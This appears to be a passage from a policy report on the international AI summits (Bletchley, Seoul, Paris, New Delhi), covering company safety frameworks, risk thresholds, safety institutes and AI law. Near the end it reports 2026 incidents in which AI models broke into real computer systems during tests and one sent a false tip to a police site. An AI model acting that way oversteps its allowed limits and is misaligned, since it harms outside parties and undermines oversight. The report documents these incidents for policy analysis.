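Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practices of all the others would have scored 54 percent. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, and they measure what companies put on paper, which may differ from what they do. The detailed findings are more useful because readers can compare them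 with the Seoul text.

In Seoul the companies had agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached a threshold. Most then used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift would count. Some put numbers on the harm they wanted to prevent. xAI's figure was more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's was thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But no company said how likely such harm would have to be for the risk to be unacceptable. Although they had all promised to explain how they chose their thresholds, none described a process for deciding how much risk to tolerate.

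Some thresholds were more precise. OpenAI set a threshold for AI that improves itself, which would be crossed if models advanced by a full generation in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months. An outsider with access to the company's records could at least argue about whether that had happened.

The promise to stop also became weaker. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system under certain conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic both allowed themselves to consider what competitors were doing when judging their own safeguards. Anthropic, for instance, might lower its required safeguards if another developer had already built an equally dangerous model without them. The Seoul text contained no such exception. The exception is defensible because one company's restraint achieves less once a rival has released the same capability, but if several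 companies rely on it, all of their standards can fall.

Companies have since revised their frameworks, often weakening their commitments. Zhu examined twelve revisions by seven developers and found that 230 of 306 material changes to existing commitments (75 percent) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. Google DeepMind, for example, had used a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress to illustrate its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The revised version refers only to "historical rates", although the company announced that it had sharpened its capability levels.

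The 75 percent figure excludes 173 new commitments that companies added in the same revisions. With those included, just under half of all changes weakened a commitment. Neither figure shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall, since that depends on how much each commitment matters.

The Seoul signatories were free to change their approach, provided they published the changes and their reasons. By Zhu's strict measure, readers could not properly identify 64 percent of the material changes from the company's own account of the revision. By a lenient measure, which accepts a mention of the general kind of commitment that changed, the figure was 30 percent. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, which is hard to reconcile with its promise. Zhu used language models for much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently. The models agreed well on whether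 a commitment had become weaker, but much less well on whether the company had announced the change, so the 75 percent figure for weakening is more reliable than the 64 percent figure for disclosure.

### The network of safety institutes

The Seoul summit also produced a plan for safety institutes to work together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya has a seat although it had endorsed only the ministers' statement, while Germany and Italy, which had endorsed the leaders' declaration, have no seats of their own.

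Members began by testing models together. Singapore, Japan and Britain led an exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists every member except the United States as a participant. A second exercise, described in the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), covered AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Testers looked at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Both exercises were meant to improve shared testing methods, which are needed to apply a threshold but do not determine which result should trigger action.

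Meanwhile, the institutes changed their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American institute had no part in the Paris summit, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) reported that in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

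The American institute still tests advanced models and has a role in the administration's framework for testing them before deployment, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Its international role has changed more. In 2025 the US Department of Commerce told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The institute is therefore unlikely to help write international thresholds for American companies.

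In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government announced this in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. All ten members stayed, including the United States.

The new name accurately describes its work in 2026. In February, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported agreement that tests should have clear objectives, that others should be able to repeat them and that reports should state how uncertain the results are. Members and industry had not settled whether testers should use a risk model, an explanation of how the ability they measure could lead to real harm. This matters for thresholds because a test score cannot show whether the danger is severe without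 some kind of risk model, such as the crude one provided by the invented numbers above.

In July the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), for independent organisations that test models. It covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and bring out a model's full ability, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The members plan to work next on tests for agents. This technical cooperation is useful and fulfils much of what the Seoul ministers planned for their institutes, but it does not include deciding what level of risk is too high.

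### Thresholds in law

Thresholds did acquire legal force, but in domestic and EU law, where the duties fall on companies and no state owes anything to another.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. Stelling and colleagues explain that providers can show they comply by signing a code of practice, and that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. The code, published in July 2025, asks signatories to define measurable tiers of risk based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They must then decide whether the risk is acceptable before going ahead. Zhu adds that they must review the framework at least once a year and send the AI Office each update within five business days, explaining how and why the framework changed. Under the Act, the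 AI Office can request information, evaluate models itself and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The legislature defined that risk partly by its size, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation.

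From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

Under these laws, a company can no longer abandon its framework without legal consequences, as it could under the Seoul commitments alone. But companies still choose their own risk thresholds. California's lawmakers defined how large a catastrophe must be and left developers to decide which capabilities come too close to causing one. Fining companies for breaking their own rules may even encourage them to write vague ones, because it is hard to prove that a company has ignored a threshold such as "meaningful uplift". The EU comes closest to outside control of the thresholds, since its regulator sees the frameworks and can test the models.

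The US federal government has so far preferred voluntary promises to binding rules. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies signed a White House accord that Indian Defense News described as voluntary and "morally binding". They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities, guard against cyber, biological and chemical threats, and work with "independent auditors". The reported terms include no risk level at which a company would have to stop. The companies in Seoul had at least promised to set such levels for themselves.

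### Was the science too immature?

A technical excuse for the governments' failure is that nobody knew how to set a sound threshold in 2024. The experts at the session before the Paris summit took this seriously. Aviation regulators have decades of accident records and a machine with one purpose, whereas frontier models are new, change constantly and do many different things, so there is little past harm from which to estimate future harm. Cohere made a similar argument in its framework for leaving out the risk of AI systems acting or replicating on their own, saying that research into it lacked mature methods and clear accounts of how the harm would arise.

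The OECD survey supports part of this. Respondents widely agreed that the limits of current tests and the lack of reliable ways to estimate risk were obstacles. They disagreed sharply over whether a developer should pause when a model crosses a capability threshold. Almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical.

Someone at the Paris session replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. Another reply is that companies and legislators wrote thresholds anyway. This shows that thresholds can be written before the science is settled, but not that they are any good, and the vagueness of the company frameworks partly supports the sceptics. Stelling and colleagues' scores also support them. A company that copied every other company's best practice would score 75 percent on governance, where it can borrow from older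 industries, but only 39 percent on risk analysis, which includes thresholds. However, companies also have a commercial interest in vague thresholds, so the low score does not only reflect scientific difficulty.

Immaturity is a much weaker excuse for producing no proposals at all. In paragraph W3 itself, the ministers acknowledged the need for more data, along with the need to turn what was already known into "empirically grounded, proactive measures". They had not asked for precise probabilities. A first proposal could have listed dangerous capabilities and required developers to tell an independent public body when a model reached one. The companies had little trouble with such a list, since most of their frameworks cover much the same dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

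The experts also agreed on several things that need no new science. On a scale from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement, they gave 1.56 to the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and 1.46 to the statement that authorities should be able to enforce them. The idea that AI companies alone should set thresholds scored −1.43, the lowest of all 98 statements. Schuett and colleagues admit that the survey may have slightly overstated support for thresholds, because it never asked directly whether they were a good idea. Respondents from the private sector were less supportive than the others of notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, averaging 0.5 against 1.33. Better tests would not settle that disagreement, because it is about who should have authority over the companies.

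## The turn to innovation at the Paris summit

When the deadline for risk thresholds passed in February 2025, France had spent most of a year preparing a summit aimed at helping more countries build and use AI, running it on cleaner energy, and attracting investment, much of it to France. Safety stayed on the programme, but only as part of one of its five topics.

### Three claims about innovation

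This was an innovation framing, in which investment, adoption and growth are the main purpose of AI diplomacy, and safety is either a condition for them or a secondary matter. People arguing about the summit often conflated three claims: that innovation matters as well as safety, that it matters more than safety, and that safety rules harm it.

Hardly anyone denies that innovation matters as well as safety. The Bletchley signatories accepted this when they asked for a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. An innovation framing depends on the judgement that innovation matters more. Whether safety rules harm innovation is a factual question, and the answer may differ from rule to rule. People can believe that a rule slows innovation and still want it, as most do with drug trials. They can also favour safety rules while putting growth first, because customers avoid products they don't trust.

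| Speaker | Strongest claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Narendra Modi, India | Innovation matters as well | Wanted governance to manage risks and also promote innovation |
| British government | Innovation matters as well | Wanted a text that reflected "opportunity and security" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Innovation matters as well | Wanted more attention to risks, but also to economic change |
| Anne Bouverot, France | Innovation matters more | Built an agenda with safety inside one of five tracks |
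| Ursula von der Leyen, EU | Innovation matters more | Spoke mainly about Europe's place in the AI race |
| Emmanuel Macron, France | Innovation matters more, and some rules harm it | Put investment first and promised simpler European rules |
| JD Vance, United States | Innovation matters more, and excessive rules harm it | Argued against "hand-wringing about safety" |

Modi's position comes from a summary of his speech by the Embassy of India, Paris (2025). Macron's position is the hardest to classify. In DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), Mark Scott quoted him promising that Europe would simplify its approach to regulation and "resynchronize with the rest of the world". But Macron also answered Vance by insisting on "rules" and a "framework of trust", according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The two positions are compatible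 if he thought Europe had too many rules but did not oppose regulation itself.

His government's record is just as mixed. *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) recounts that France had joined Germany and Italy in trying to loosen the EU's AI Act, arguing that it could put companies such as Mistral AI, the leading French developer, out of business. But a week before the summit, France announced INESIA, its equivalent of a safety institute.

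### How France built the agenda

Macron chose Bouverot to prepare the summit. She was an engineer with a doctorate in AI who had led the mobile phone operators' international trade body and co-chaired France's commission on AI. In July 2024, she explained the summit's change of name on a podcast by the Washington AI Network (2024). She said the word "safety" tends to focus attention on risks and so to "prevent people from being on the front foot". She chose "action" because, after two summits, people would want to see that governments were not "just meeting to meet".

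Bouverot proposed strengthening the existing voluntary commitments through technical standards instead of adding new ones. Companies would publish how well they met the standards, which could have been more demanding than new promises. But she also asked what a summit about frontier models would mean to citizens around the world, and said she would rather talk about detecting cancer, changing education and dealing with climate change. The Carnegie Endowment gave similar advice that month. It said many countries worried most about missing out on AI, so France would inspire more of them by focusing on openness and innovation than on future risks.

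The summit also had a commercial purpose. Bouverot described it to Maddyness, a French start-up magazine, as a mix of diplomacy, VivaTech and Choose France. VivaTech is a technology trade fair, and Choose France is a yearly gathering at Versailles where the government courts foreign investors.

From June 2024, groups of officials, companies, researchers and campaigners worked on five tracks: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. According to the French presidency's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, more than 700 people took part, under a steering committee drawn from some 40 countries and international institutions. Safety was part of the trust track and was now a means to the organisers' overarching aim of public-interest AI. They called safety and security "central to trust", and trust a prerequisite for that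 aim.

The organizers promised in the press kit to address serious risks from malicious use and to take stock of the companies' safety commitments. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, by Laura Caroli, reports that the companies instead used the main stage to show new products rather than their safety frameworks.

Frontier risk had dropped out of France's main plans for the summit by November 2024. *AI Action Summit* (Council of the European Union, 2024), a note from France to EU ministers, listed misinformation, bias, malicious use and the digital divide among its "legitimate risks and concerns", but not loss of control. The three main results it proposed for the summit were a platform to help countries build AI capacity, more sustainable AI, and clearer and more inclusive global governance.

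The note does not mention India as co-chair. Agence France-Presse reported that role in mid-January 2025, less than four weeks before the summit, in Firstpost's *Modi, Macron, Musk & Trump* (2025). India sat on the steering committee and all five working groups, and co-chaired the one on governance, so it probably influenced the results. But France had set the five tracks before it announced a co-chair, and the turn away from frontier risk had already begun.

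### What the governments endorsed

In the statement of the AI Action Summit, participants set six priorities:

- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides;
- ensuring that it is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy";
- helping innovation thrive while avoiding market concentration;
- encouraging uses that benefit workers and support sustainable growth;
- making AI sustainable for people and the planet;
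- strengthening international cooperation on governance.

"Safe" is the fifth of seven adjectives in the second priority, and no priority deals with dangerous capabilities.

The most concrete result was a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, meaning AI that serves social needs the market may neglect. It was to support shared datasets, open models, computing power, training and audits. Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* lists the nine founding members as Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. The initiative became a foundation called Current AI, which France announced with a $400 million endowment.

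Energy was a new subject for the summits. Participants welcomed an observatory, run with the International Energy Agency, to track how much energy AI uses. The organisers had warned in their press kit that the AI industry's energy needs would be ten times higher in 2026 than in 2023, which they called unsustainable. France was also advertising its nuclear power. Macron told the audience that America might "drill, baby, drill" but that in France it was "plug, baby, plug" (Davies, 2025, *Devoid of any meaning*).

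Participants agreed to create a network of observatories to study how AI changes workplaces, training and education. Bouverot had said in July that some jobs would disappear, new ones would appear, and about 80 percent would change. The observatories could help governments prepare for these changes, but no participant committed to protecting or retraining a particular number of workers.

One paragraph of the Paris statement deals with the two earlier summits. It opens with the claim that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", which treats safety as a condition of growth. Participants then praised the two summits but did not take up their unfinished work. They also did not mention the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio and his colleagues had published twelve days before the Paris summit opened.

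The organisers treated that report in much the same way. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that they relegated discussion of it to a back room. Other participants hastily arranged their own sessions on security threats and company frameworks in hotels around the city, and safety experts mostly talked to each other.

### The investment announcements

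Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI over the next few years. This included an expected €30–50 billion from the United Arab Emirates for a very large data centre campus and €20 billion from Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm.

Von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, then launched InvestAI, with a headline figure of €200 billion. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of more than 60 companies and investors, pledged to invest €150 billion of that over five years, and the Commission's programme added €50 billion. About €20 billion was for four "gigafactories", large computing centres for training advanced models.

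These plans covered several years, and nobody at the summit could know how much of the money investors would eventually spend, but they give some idea of the hosts' priorities. Current AI, which France had called its main deliverable, had an endowment of less than half of 1 percent of the French investment figure. The two sums need not be equal, since data centres cost far more than datasets and training courses.

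### Vance's argument against safety rules

Vance told the leaders on 11 February that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. His speech, transcribed in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), contains an argument with four premises:

1. AI could start a new industrial revolution, comparable to the one that followed the steam engine.
2. This will happen only if innovators can take risks, and excessive regulation would deter them.
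3. The people who demand safety regulation most aggressively are often those who already lead the market, so governments should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the incumbents.
4. Authoritarian states use AI for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence, and countries that buy their technology become dependent on them.

He concluded that governments should favour growth, keep regulation light and choose the United States as their partner. He accepted international regulation that helps people create AI "rather than strangles it". He warned that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

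Vance's argument depends most on its premise about regulation, and his evidence for that premise came from other fields. He criticised the EU's Digital Services Act for making companies police misinformation, and its privacy law, the GDPR, for imposing compliance costs that lead some small firms to block European users. Neither law is about dangerous capabilities in frontier models. Privacy law also reaches almost every business that handles personal data, whereas a duty to test the most powerful models would fall on a handful of developers. Vance warned against "excessive" regulation, which is harmful by definition, but did not address the harder question of when regulation becomes excessive.

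A better version of his point is that nobody knows in advance which rules will turn out to be excessive, so governments might do best to start with few and add more as they learn. This advice works better for harms that a government can correct after the first complaints, such as bias in a hiring tool, than for irreversible ones, such as a biological attack.

The suspicion of incumbents is reasonable, because a large company can bear the fixed cost of compliance more easily than a start-up. But not all incumbents wanted rules. In 2024 OpenAI, Meta and Google had opposed a California bill that would have required the largest developers to guard against catastrophic risks. A company may also profit from a rule that protects the public, so its motives don't determine whether the rule is good.

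The premise about authoritarian states gives a country a stronger reason not to slow down alone than to reject rules that its rivals would also follow. Vance largely ruled out such shared rules by warning that partnering with authoritarian regimes "never pays off in the long-term". Yet he also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and to keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries. That would be hard to do without imposing some requirements on the companies that hold them.

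### Why the American and British refusals pulled apart

The United States shared much of the summit's enthusiasm for growth but refused to endorse the statement, giving no formal reason. Caroli reported that the Americans disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh cited a Times report that Washington had insisted beforehand that the statement not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. If so, the final text met one of the three conditions. It does not mention existential risk, but it has a passage on energy and the environment and refers to UN resolutions.

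A government spokesperson said Britain had not signed the declaration because the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security" (quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated this almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords five months later. Downing Street also said the text did not reflect the British position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025).

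Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what in the declaration the British government disagreed with. That is because Britain objected to what was missing, and it described the gaps accurately. The word "security" does not appear in the declaration. On governance, participants listed about a dozen existing bodies and initiatives and called for less duplication, but did not propose which body should do what.

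RUSI thought Britain's refusal could show a willingness to defend the legacy of Bletchley. This is less convincing given that Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later, even though that text did not address risk. Britain had also agreed with enough in Paris to sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

The Law Gazette observed that Britain and the United States had refused to sign "apparently for contrary reasons". This left the French with no easy amendment. Clearer language on global governance would have helped win over Britain, but it would also have added to the multilateralism that the Americans reportedly disliked. Removing the language on diversity and the environment might have helped win over Washington, but it would not have addressed Britain's objections. Security was the one subject on which the two countries' wishes could have overlapped. Ó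 hÉigeartaigh argued that a separate process on the security of the most advanced models would be easier for the United States to accept than a broad one, because it would require fewer rules across the rest of society.

### Was Paris a missed opportunity?

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement. He expected AI systems comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted the next summit to prioritize keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states, security risks including misuse and loss of control, and the disruption of work. He also said governments should enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and help outsiders measure dangerous capabilities. Vance would presumably have called this an incumbent asking for regulation, but Amodei agreed with him that democracies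 should lead.

David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that the statement did not adequately address existing harms or unequal access to computing power. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique said that words such as "sustainable" and "inclusive" mean nothing without a shared understanding of them, though she liked the plan for an energy observatory. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, blamed the refusals to sign on the weakness of the text. That could explain Britain's refusal, but it doesn't fit the known American objections.

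The French replied that the earlier agenda had been too speculative and too narrow. Bouverot opened the summit by declaring it high time to "move from science fiction to the real world" of AI applications, according to China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025). Ó hÉigeartaigh took this as a dismissal of existential risk. Bouverot's recorded words are less explicit, but she had told an interviewer before the summit that there was no evidence at the time that AI systems could escape human control. She said more mildly, in an agency report carried by the Pakistani newspaper The News, that the organisers did not want to talk "only about the risks".

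The French had a good case that the earlier agenda was too narrow. They counted only seven countries that took part in all the major international AI initiatives, and 119 that took part in none. A summit on frontier models offered most of those governments little they could use. But the hosts could have broadened the agenda without dropping the old one. Participants were still discussing dangerous capabilities in nearby hotels, and could have kept a paragraph on them alongside those on energy and jobs.

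Amodei answered the charge of speculation with a testable prediction. He said in an interview on the podcast Hard Fork that when people looked back in 2026 and 2027, some of those at the summit would "look like fools" (quoted in Reece, 2025).

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had carried on recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they did. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. In October Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, including a false tip that a Claude model had sent to a police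 site about unsolved murders.

Several companies have now recorded small examples of loss of control, as the Bletchley organisers defined the term. None was a catastrophe or came close to a system that nobody can switch off, and human mistakes contributed to the break-ins. Still, these incidents make Bouverot's claim that there was no evidence look much weaker than it did in February 2025. They also strengthen the case for her proposal of testing standards and published results, which could help outsiders find such failures earlier.

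After the Paris summit, Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that a major security incident might make governments pay attention to AI risk again. The companies disclosed these incidents after the New Delhi summit, so the Geneva summit in June 2027 will be the first where governments can respond to them.

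## Access and sovereignty at the New Delhi summit

India called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit and wanted delegates to discuss how countries that do not build frontier models could use AI in farming, health, education and public services. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) puts attendance at roughly 600,000, compared with about 150 at Bletchley. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) puts it at 300,000 and describes the event as more of a trade show than a policy conference. Much of the discussion was about two separate issues, access to AI and control over it.

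### Access, sovereignty and self-sufficiency

A country has *access* to AI if its people and institutions can obtain and afford it. It has *AI sovereignty* to the extent that it can build, run or choose AI systems without depending on another state or a foreign company. *Self-sufficiency* would mean producing everything at home, from the minerals in the chips to the finished application.

Suppose a health ministry rents a chatbot from an American company to answer patients' questions. The country has access to AI, but very little sovereignty if the ministry has no other supplier, because the company could double its price or the US government could forbid the sale. The country could gain some sovereignty by running a freely downloadable model on computers in its own territory, although the chips would probably still be foreign.

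Politicians use the term "sovereignty" more loosely. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* lists national language models, domestic chip factories and rules about where companies store data among the policies described this way. These policies protect against different risks. For example, a law that keeps patients' records in the country doesn't help if the supplier withdraws the model.

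*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a report by Brookings and the Brussels research institute CEPS, treats sovereignty as a matter of degree and argues that almost no country can be fully independent. AI depends on a "stack" of layers: minerals and energy, chips, networks, data centres, data, models and applications, along with skilled people and rules. A few countries dominate several of these layers. China does much of the world's refining of critical minerals. The most advanced chips depend on American designs, Taiwanese factories, Dutch and Japanese machines and South Korean memory. A shortage in one layer affects all the others, so a country that controlled most of the stack could still be cut off. Large producers also have lower costs, so a small country that duplicated their work might pay more for a worse product.

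Tanner and colleagues instead recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government lists what it depends on at each layer, reduces the dependencies it can, finds several suppliers for the rest and insists on technical standards that make switching easier. Most countries have the best prospects in applications and in adapting models to local needs. Singapore, for example, put about $52 million into a project to develop models for Southeast Asian languages, without trying to rival the frontier developers.

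Both institutes receive donations from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon or its cloud business, and these companies would sell more if governments stopped trying to build their own systems. The institutes deny that donors influence their findings, and anyone can check the facts about chips and minerals. The Carnegie Endowment also concluded in September 2026 that self-sufficiency is impossible for most countries. But that conclusion does not settle how much dependence is safe, because the answer depends on how far a country can trust its suppliers.

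### The declaration's seven pillars

Governments organised the New Delhi Declaration around seven "chakras", or pillars. In the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), each pillar has a short passage on why the subject matters, followed by one or more voluntary products that the governments noted or recognised.

| Pillar | Voluntary product | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Wider access to basic AI resources; support for local innovation |
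| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons | Successful uses of AI that other countries can copy |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, with a guidance note | Shared tools, benchmarks and good practice |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Links between research institutions, which pool their capacity |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge | Wider use of AI across society |
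| Human capital | Principles for reskilling; a workforce playbook | Training for workers and officials |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles; an infrastructure playbook | AI that uses less energy and withstands disruption |

Each entry in the Impact Commons records what an AI tool achieved and what money, staff and technology it needed. One describes Adalat AI, a tool used in Indian courtrooms. It needs few resources and suits common-law courts, so African countries with a similar legal history are now trying it. Singh and colleagues work at Carnegie India, which contributed to the Commons, but they warn that it could decay without permanent funding and upkeep. They also suggest adding failed projects, which seems important because a minister who reads only about successes will get a flattering picture of what AI can do.

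Because the energy principles are voluntary, they may change little. India has signed up to them, but developers there can build a data centre without a comprehensive environmental impact assessment, and the government's efficiency benchmarks are only advisory. Singh and colleagues expect Indian data centres to use 358 billion litres of water in 2030, up from 150 billion in 2025. Almost 600 million people in India already face high to extreme water stress.

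The summit's individual outputs also had less support than its declaration. Only 25 countries and organisations endorsed the charter on access, while the ministry's latest list of the declaration's supporters has 90 countries, up from 87 on an earlier list.

The words "risk" and "safety" do not occur in the New Delhi declaration. Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul leaders' declaration and six in the Paris statement. The nearest equivalent in the New Delhi text is a clause in the third pillar, where governments noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They did not explain whose security they meant or what threatened it. In response, they pointed to "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that "enable innovation". Governments at Bletchley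 had used "potential" to qualify catastrophic harm, whereas in New Delhi they applied it to "security aspects", a phrase that was already vague.

The drafters probably avoided the word "safety" on purpose. The working group was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the corresponding pillar is called "Secure and Trusted AI". The group had proposed an AI *Safety* Commons, a shared repository to help countries of the Global South test AI systems. The governments recognised a *Trusted* AI Commons with much the same purpose, which is most likely the same project renamed.

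### What the companies promised

On 19 February, India announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which 13 AI developers had signed. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, along with Indian developers such as Sarvam AI and BharatGen.

The developers voluntarily promised to publish, by the next summit, anonymised and aggregated findings on how people use their systems, to help governments understand AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also promised to improve how they test models in different languages and cultures. They are expected to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima framework, a G7 scheme run by the OECD in which developers disclose how they manage their systems.

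All seven international companies named above had also signed the Seoul commitments, in which they promised to set limits on their own conduct and to hold back a model if they could not make it safe enough. In New Delhi they promised to study their products and share some of what they learned, but these promises would not require them to withhold a model, whatever they found. The new promises are easier to keep, because the companies already hold the usage data and have a commercial reason to make their models work in more languages. Governments may still find them useful, since they cannot easily collect such data themselves. The first promise has a deadline, so anyone can check in Geneva in June 2027 whether the companies have published anything.

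The language promise has some bearing on safety, because a model that gives sound medical advice in English may give bad advice in Tagalog. Current tests might miss this, according to Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, because many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark and some tests are merely translations. An English health test translated into an Indian language might contain little about tuberculosis, which is far more common in India than in most of the West. Bhatia and colleagues want local experts to help design the tests, independent evaluators to run some of them and companies to publish the results, but the reported terms require none of this.

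*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, thought it a good sign to have any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute was less pleased, saying that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome.

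### The developing countries' case for access

India and other developing countries regarded access to AI as part of governing it. Their case starts from the fact that AI will affect their people whoever builds it. Their clinics, courts and schools will use systems designed mainly for other societies, and their workers will compete with the same machines as workers elsewhere.

They also have few resources to build or adapt such systems. The United States and China control roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Nolan. Even India, which is much better placed than most, has only about 3 percent of the world's data centre capacity, though it generates nearly 20 percent of the world's data. Poorer countries often lack the technical staff to use AI well even when they can afford it.

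Poorer countries also had little say in the first summit's agenda. Britain invited few African or Latin American governments to Bletchley and asked its guests to discuss models that hardly any of them could build or inspect. Yet who gets computing power, data and training affects whose needs AI serves and who can bargain over its rules. On this view, access is a governance issue, and poorer countries should not have to wait for it until richer ones finish discussing safety.

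The premises are sound, although the complaint about the agenda applies less to Paris, where India was co-chair. The conclusion follows if governance includes the distribution of power over AI. But it justifies more than the declaration provides, because using a system gives a country no say in how its owner develops it, and a repository of success stories does not change who owns the computers. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed a global fund for AI with a target of $3 billion. The four largest American AI companies planned to spend more than 200 times that on infrastructure in 2026.

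India also had interests that poorer countries do not share. Its electronics minister expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and advanced technology over two years, and the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani pledged $110 billion and $100 billion over longer periods. A country without such firms or such a large market cannot expect similar investment from hosting a summit.

More seriously, access does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. An engineered pathogen would cross borders, and countries with few hospitals would probably suffer most. Konark Bhandari, in the collection by Singh and colleagues, cites a warning that countries including India risk "capturing the harms of AI while reaping minimal benefits" and may face adversaries armed with frontier AI. Developing countries therefore have a reason to want frontier risk on the agenda. Wider access could even increase the danger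 if it gave the most capable models to more people who might misuse them.

Supporters of the Indian agenda can reply that most of the tools they want to spread, such as software for courts or farms, are narrow and would be of little use to a terrorist. Developing countries have few frontier developers to regulate, so they may do more for safety by acquiring the skills and computers to test the models they import. A government that benefits from AI also has more reason to join talks about its dangers.

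These are good reasons to add access to the agenda, but they don't explain why frontier risk had to be left out of the text. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, both endorsed the text, so a paragraph on severe risks could have been addressed mainly to them. India may have feared that the United States would not endorse a text with such a paragraph.

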